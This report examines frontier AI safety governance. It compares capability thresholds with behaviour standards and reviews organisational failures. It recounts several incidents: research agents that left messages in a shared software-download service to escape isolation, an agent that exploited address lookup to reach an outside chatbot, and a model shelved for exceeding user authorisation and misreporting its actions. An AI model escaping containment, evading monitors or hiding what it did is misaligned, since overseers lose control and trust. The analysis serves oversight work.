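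OpenAI now also favours a shared international approach to deciding when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its proposal to require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed limit. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI hasn't said where the limit would be or what would count as passing. Shared limits would answer the argument from competition, but they would also require the kind of inspectors that the US defence department couldn't find enough of for its contractors.

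### Does the ability track the danger?

The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for capability thresholds because the most capable model didn't cause it. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved. According to 日本時事新聞, the main cause was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one threshold below Critical. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages in a shared service for downloading software components, then used it to reach the internet.

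The agents had to be capable to break in, but they also needed a route out, a task that gave them a reason to take it, and no one watching them. A more capable model that was better isolated might only have failed its test.

Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* makes a related criticism, that OpenAI's framework covers only threats that someone has named in advance and can measure, so an unlisted danger would trigger nothing. It also objects that the framework expects ordinary layers of protection to be enough even for very capable models. Developers can't test for a danger nobody has thought of, but isolation and monitoring can still limit the damage from it, which is one reason to have a minimum of both at every capability level.

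OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much behaviour matters. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, says the decision was made because the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within what the user had authorised and at reporting truthfully what it had done.

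OpenAI therefore stopped GPT-6.1 because it failed a standard for behaviour, not because it had a new dangerous ability. OpenAI had already concluded that Astra met its highest cyber threshold, and it responded by strengthening the safeguards for release. A capability threshold would not have distinguished GPT-6.1 from an equally able model that followed its instructions and told the truth, but an agent that oversteps its authority and hides it is harder to supervise at any level of ability. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's December tests, so holding out for better behaviour evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from producing a strong product.

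Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The same managers could have lowered the standard, and outsiders would have had little to compare it with. OpenAI knows the model best, which is a good practical reason for it to make the first judgement but doesn't explain why it should also make the final one. A regulator could let developers design the behaviour tests but require them to publish the pass mark before seeing the results.

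OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it shelved GPT-6.1. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI thinks developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it considers safety cases as rigorous as aviation's to be a distant goal. Unlike a threshold, this requirement would apply to every such run, and the developer would have to consider the model's ability, behaviour and surroundings together.

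### Which failures were failures of capacity?

Some of these problems came from weak science or from competition. Others were failures of organisation, which a good maturity assessment might have found.

| Problem | Kind of problem | Could an assessor have found it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody monitored the model that escaped in July | Incomplete coverage, and a wrong estimate of the model | The missing coverage, yes; the wrong estimate, probably not |
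| A shared service gave isolated agents a way out | Weak isolation | Yes, by attacking it |
| OpenAI set detailed requirements for Critical models only after Astra approached the threshold | Late planning | Yes, by asking for the plan |
| Staff took hours to stop an agent in September | Slow response | Yes, with a drill |
| Biology tests gave unclear answers | Weak science | No |
| Anthropic couldn't reach the highest security alone | Lack of outside help | It could confirm the gap but not close it |

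The first row combines two mistakes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that monitoring wasn't running because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous. An assessor with a list of all research runs could have identified the unmonitored ones without knowing what the model could do. But if the assessor had accepted OpenAI's ranking of the dangers, the gap would have looked like a sensible use of limited resources.

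The late planning is the clearest failure of preparedness. OpenAI published a Critical threshold in December 2023. In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company still hadn't specified what it would do if a model crossed that threshold. When Astra approached it in August 2026, much research had to stop while engineers built better isolation, and a significant number of tasks were still waiting 11 days later. An assessor could have found this gap just by asking OpenAI what it would do if its next model were Critical. The framework's general promise of safeguards during development would have been an inadequate answer.

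An incident on 20 September tested the repaired system. An agent in training exploited a flaw in how its environment looked up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. Under a standard OpenAI set in August for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this was such an alert, the response took about five times as long as the standard allowed. The software worked, so the delay came from the people or their instructions.

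OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent barriers. The system for stopping research models within 35 seconds addresses technical delays, but not the time people need to decide. If a stop order could already take effect quickly, that decision time made up most of the delay.

Staffing is harder to judge from outside. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An assessor with access to the company could have settled the practical question by asking who runs the tests for dangerous abilities, who can stop a training run at night, and whether those people had the same authority before July.

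A general maturity level would probably have missed most of these problems. OpenAI says its security programme follows the international standard ISO 27001 and undergoes regular outside evaluation. If that programme already covered the research systems in July, it didn't reveal that a service for downloading software could also be used to post messages and to get out of the research environment. A much narrower assessment would have been useful, in which testers tried to get out of the research environment, raised a false alarm at night, and timed how long it took someone to stop the model.
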